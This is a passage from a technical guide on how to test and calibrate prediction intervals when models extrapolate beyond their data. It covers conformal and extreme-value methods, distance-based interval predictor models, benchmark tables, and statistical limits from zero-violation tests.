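Conformal intervals can also become infinite without any change in the inputs, if there are too few calibration cases. With nine cases, a 95 percent interval requires the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. In general, this happens whenever the allowed miss rate α is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. A flood authority that wants 99.99 percent coverage therefore needs at least 9,999 cases to get a finite interval.

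Pasche and colleagues use extreme value theory to estimate errors larger than any in the calibration set. They choose a high threshold u, such as the error that 5 percent of the calibration cases exceed, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the errors above it. This distribution has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and it approximates the tail of most common distributions. If a share s of the errors exceeds u, the error that a share α exceeds is about

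u + (σ/ξ)·((s/α)^ξ − 1).

The result is sensitive to the shape parameter ξ. With s = 5 percent, α = 0.01 percent and σ = 1, it is 8.6 above the threshold if ξ is 0.1 and 18.2 above it if ξ is 0.3. To allow for this, the team uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the result instead of the best estimate.

In simulations, the best estimate often gave too little coverage at the highest confidence levels. The most cautious confidence interval reached the stated coverage in nearly every setting, although its calculation could fail when the calibration set was small. Pasche and colleagues also predicted the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the 99.99 percent level, ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, while the new ones were finite and the flow exceeded them no more often than intended. They point out that their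 method, unlike ordinary conformal prediction, has no guarantee for a finite sample.

This method can extrapolate to errors larger than those observed, but it can't extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs. The errors of the least-squares line between x = 0 and x = 2 never exceed 0.67, and no analysis of their tail would suggest an error of 3.33 at x = 3. For the river, the team left out all data after 1999 because of a major shift in the distribution.

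### Making the error depend on distance

In *Conformalised Imprecise Inference for Robust Extrapolation Under Limited Data*, Chen and Ferson (2026) focus on inputs outside the data and calibrate the error as a function of distance.

1. Each input gets a distance score, its Mahalanobis distance from the training data.
2. For a calibration set that spans all distances, with extra cases near the edge, they measure the gap between prediction and observation. Predictions can be whole probability distributions, so the gap is the area between two cumulative probability curves. If the prediction is a single number, this is just the absolute error.
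3. They fit two polynomials in the distance, one above all the gaps and one below, as close together as possible. This pair is an interval predictor model.
4. For a new input no farther out than the farthest training input, they use the midpoint between the two curves. For an input farther out, they use the upper curve.
5. They widen the prediction to include every distribution within that gap of it.

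Using the upper curve beyond the data is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't give a guarantee there. *Learning bounds on a model*, an online guide for engineers, explains that interval predictor models have a proven reliability for further data from the same source. Its worked example fits quadratic curves to 100 noisy points, and the resulting interval is proven to contain at least 77 percent of new points. Past the farthest calibration case, the upper curve is an extrapolated polynomial, which makes it unstable.

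The running dataset shows what can go wrong, even with straight lines in place of higher polynomials. The least-squares line misses by 0.67 at the centre of the data and by 0.33 at both ends, where the Mahalanobis distance is 1. A straight line through these errors falls to zero at a distance of 2, which is the distance of x = 3, so it would predict no error there. The errors found earlier by withholding each point in turn give a better estimate. They were 1 at distance 0 and 2 at distance 2.12, and the line through them gives 1.9 at x = 3, still well below the true error of 3.33.

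### Full coverage and its price

Chen and Ferson tested the method on eight public datasets, which they divided into near and far cases by distance score. They compared it with a single network that predicts its own error bar and with a Bayesian mixture, which combines many networks with different plausible parameters. The table gives the coverage on far cases for models trained on half of the training data. The last two columns give the new method's average width divided by the range that contains the central 90 percent of outcomes.

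| Dataset | Single network | Bayesian mixture | New method | Width, near cases | Width, far cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 15% | 94% | 100% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Concrete | 62% | 99% | 100% | 2.5 | 13.0 |
| Building energy | 62% | 100% | 100% | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Robot arm | 86% | 100% | 100% | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Ship propulsion | 50% | 100% | 100% | 235 | 242 |
| Power plant | 73% | 100% | 100% | 65 | 75 |
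| Wine | 45% | 100% | 100% | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| Yacht | 46% | 89% | 100% | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The coverage was perfect, but on far cases the new method's intervals were wider than the central 90 percent range of outcomes for every dataset. An interval that ignored the inputs and always gave that range would have a width of 1 and cover 90 percent of all cases. For the power plant, the new method's interval was about 75 times as wide as that range, so it gave the user no information about the output.

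The power-plant and ship intervals were also nearly as wide for near cases, so distance accounts for little of their width. They were far wider than the errors required. In the engineering benchmark, which used the same power-plant data and withheld the hottest hours, typical prediction errors rose by a factor of only 1.4. On five of the eight datasets, the Bayesian mixture already covered every far case. Chen and Ferson don't report the width of its intervals, so it's unclear which method was more efficient.

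The interval width did change with distance for concrete, wine and Boston housing. In a separate analysis of the wine data, coverage stayed roughly constant across distance bands while the intervals widened. A bound should behave this way, but we could not have seen this from a single coverage figure for the whole test set.

### A test protocol

The following test imitates extrapolation with the data already available.

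1. **Withhold the farthest data or whole groups.** If the model will face hotter weather or older concrete, sort the cases by temperature or age. Otherwise sort them by a distance score. Wizgall and colleagues divided their data into five shells by Mahalanobis distance and withheld the outermost one. They kept the number of training cases the same as in their ordinary test, so that a lack of data couldn't explain the difference.
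2. **Fit, calibrate and test in successive bands.** For example, fit the model to the inner three fifths of the data, calibrate the bound on the next fifth and test it on the last. The test band must not influence any choice, including the choice of model settings.
3. **Report the results by distance band.** Each band needs its number of independent cases, its coverage, the average and largest size of the violations, and the average width of the intervals.
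4. **Extend the trend only as far as the test reached.** Beyond that distance, the bound rests on an assumption that the test has not checked.

Suppose we have many exact observations of y = x² between 0 and 2. The inner three fifths lie within 0.6 of x = 1, and the best-fitting straight line there is 2x − 0.88. Its error at a distance r from the centre is |r² − 0.12|. In the calibration band, where r runs from 0.6 to 0.8, the error rises from 0.24 to 0.52. We compare two bounds for the outermost fifth, where r runs from 0.8 to 1. One stays at the largest calibration error, 0.52, and the other extrapolates linearly from the errors at the two ends of the calibration band.

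| | Constant bound | Rising bound |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage in the test band | 0% | 0% |
| Largest violation in the test band | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Bound at x = 3 | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| True error at x = 3 | 3.88 | 3.88 |

The two bounds have equally poor coverage, but the rising one's violations are small enough to show that it is nearly right. Multiplying it by 1.1 is just enough to cover the whole test band. The test supports this corrected bound only up to x = 2. It fails again immediately beyond that point, and at x = 3 it gives 2.4 when the true error is 3.9.

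Settings chosen on the inner data may not help in the outer bands. In the benchmark, the researchers tuned each model on part of its training data. The improvement there had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the improvement on random test cases, but only 0.04 with the improvement on the hardest shifts. When extrapolation matters, reporting results for several reasonable settings is better than reporting only the one that did best inside the data.

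### What zero violations prove

Suppose a bound passes all n tests in a band. If its true violation rate is v and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − v)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives v ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 tests without a violation, we can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the violation rate is below about 3 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, we need about 300 tests without a violation.

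Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that the absence of such events does not prove that a drug is harmless, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule separately to each age group or sex. The limit should likewise be calculated separately for each distance band. If 300 tests without a violation are spread evenly over five bands, the limit is 1 percent for the whole set but 5 percent for the outermost band. If there are violations, an exact binomial calculation gives the limit instead. Two violations in 100 tests, for example, give a limit of about 6 percent.

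The count must include only independent tests. A hundred time steps from one simulated crash are closer to one test than to 100. If a modeller withholds seven groups in turn and the bound holds for all of them, it could still fail for up to 35 percent of new groups, according to the exact calculation. For the river forecasts, the 38 test years contain about 13,900 days, so even a perfect record would only show that the violation rate is below about 0.02 percent, twice the intended rate. The real limit is higher because floods last for several days, so the days are not independent.

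The limit also applies only to inputs like those in the test. A thousand successes with concrete up to a year old give no upper limit on the failure rate for ten-year-old concrete.

### Signs of a bad bound

*The width stays flat while the distance rises.* A simple check is to divide the average spread on far cases by the average spread on near ones. *SPARC* (2026), a study of methods for finding new materials, reports this ratio. A ratio near 1 is a warning. Models made of decision trees often fail this way, because they predict a constant beyond the last training value. In one test in the benchmark, the training buildings had glazing of up to 25 percent. For buildings with 40 percent, two tree-based methods still predicted the average heating load they had learned at 25 percent, which was 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre. The true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals covered the true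 load for 2 to 4 percent of these buildings.

Calibrating on nearby cases doesn't help because the interval is in the wrong place and its width doesn't indicate how large the error is. The solution is to use a model that can follow the trend, or to set the width from distance and the errors on withheld far cases. *SPARC* multiplies the spread by a factor that rises from one to four with distance, but the width can stop growing once the factor reaches four.

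*The width rises, but too slowly.* This is common with ensembles. In the benchmark's hardest tests, the ensemble's width had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its error, but its intervals covered only 60 percent of cases. Multiplying the widths by a constant may be enough if the modeller sets the constant using some withheld far cases and tests it on others.

*The violations cluster in one region.* Under a mild shift, most methods in the benchmark covered 5 to 10 percentage points less in their worst subgroup than on average. A cluster often means that the model lacks a feature or that the system behaves differently there. The modeller should look for the cause first. If the region has enough cases, it can be calibrated separately. Otherwise, the bound should exclude it. A cluster in time, as with the carbon monoxide sensor, calls for fresh measurements during use, because the inputs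 may look normal and only the growing errors reveal the change.

*The bound is wider than the possible range.* One Gaussian process in the benchmark covered every far case for a ship's engine, but its intervals were twice as wide as the range of the outcome. If the output has true physical limits, cutting the interval off at those limits does not reduce coverage. If the interval still spans the full range, the bound is uninformative and the modeller should say so. Finding out which part of the calculation produces the width is also useful. For the ship's engine, a different kernel reduced the coverage from 100 to 80 percent and the width from 2 to 1.4 times the range. The kernel was therefore an important assumption, and the training data could not show which kernel was right.

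### When the bound is too wide to use

Reducing a safety factor until the interval looks useful discards the evidence behind the factor and produces a bound that has not passed any test. There are three better options.

The first option is to collect data in the region, the only option that adds information about the truth there. Even one measurement partway there can help. In the running dataset, the Lipschitz envelope with L = 6 runs from −2 to 10 at x = 3. Measuring y = 6.25 at x = 2.5 narrows it to between 3.25 and 9.25. If measurements are expensive, it is usually best to measure where the bound is widest among the inputs that matter for the decision.

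The second option is to decline to predict. The case then needs a fallback, such as a human expert, a cautious default or a larger engineering margin. The benchmark recommends reporting how often the system declines, because one that declines 98 percent of the difficult cases leaves nearly all of them to the fallback.

The third option is to defend a stronger assumption. The modeller may know from physics that an output can't decrease, levels off at a known value or obeys a conservation law. If we know y never falls as x rises, the lower edge of the same envelope at x = 3 moves up from −2 to 4, its value at x = 2. The modeller should state the assumption next to the bound, justify it without relying on the training data, and show how much wider the bound would be without it.
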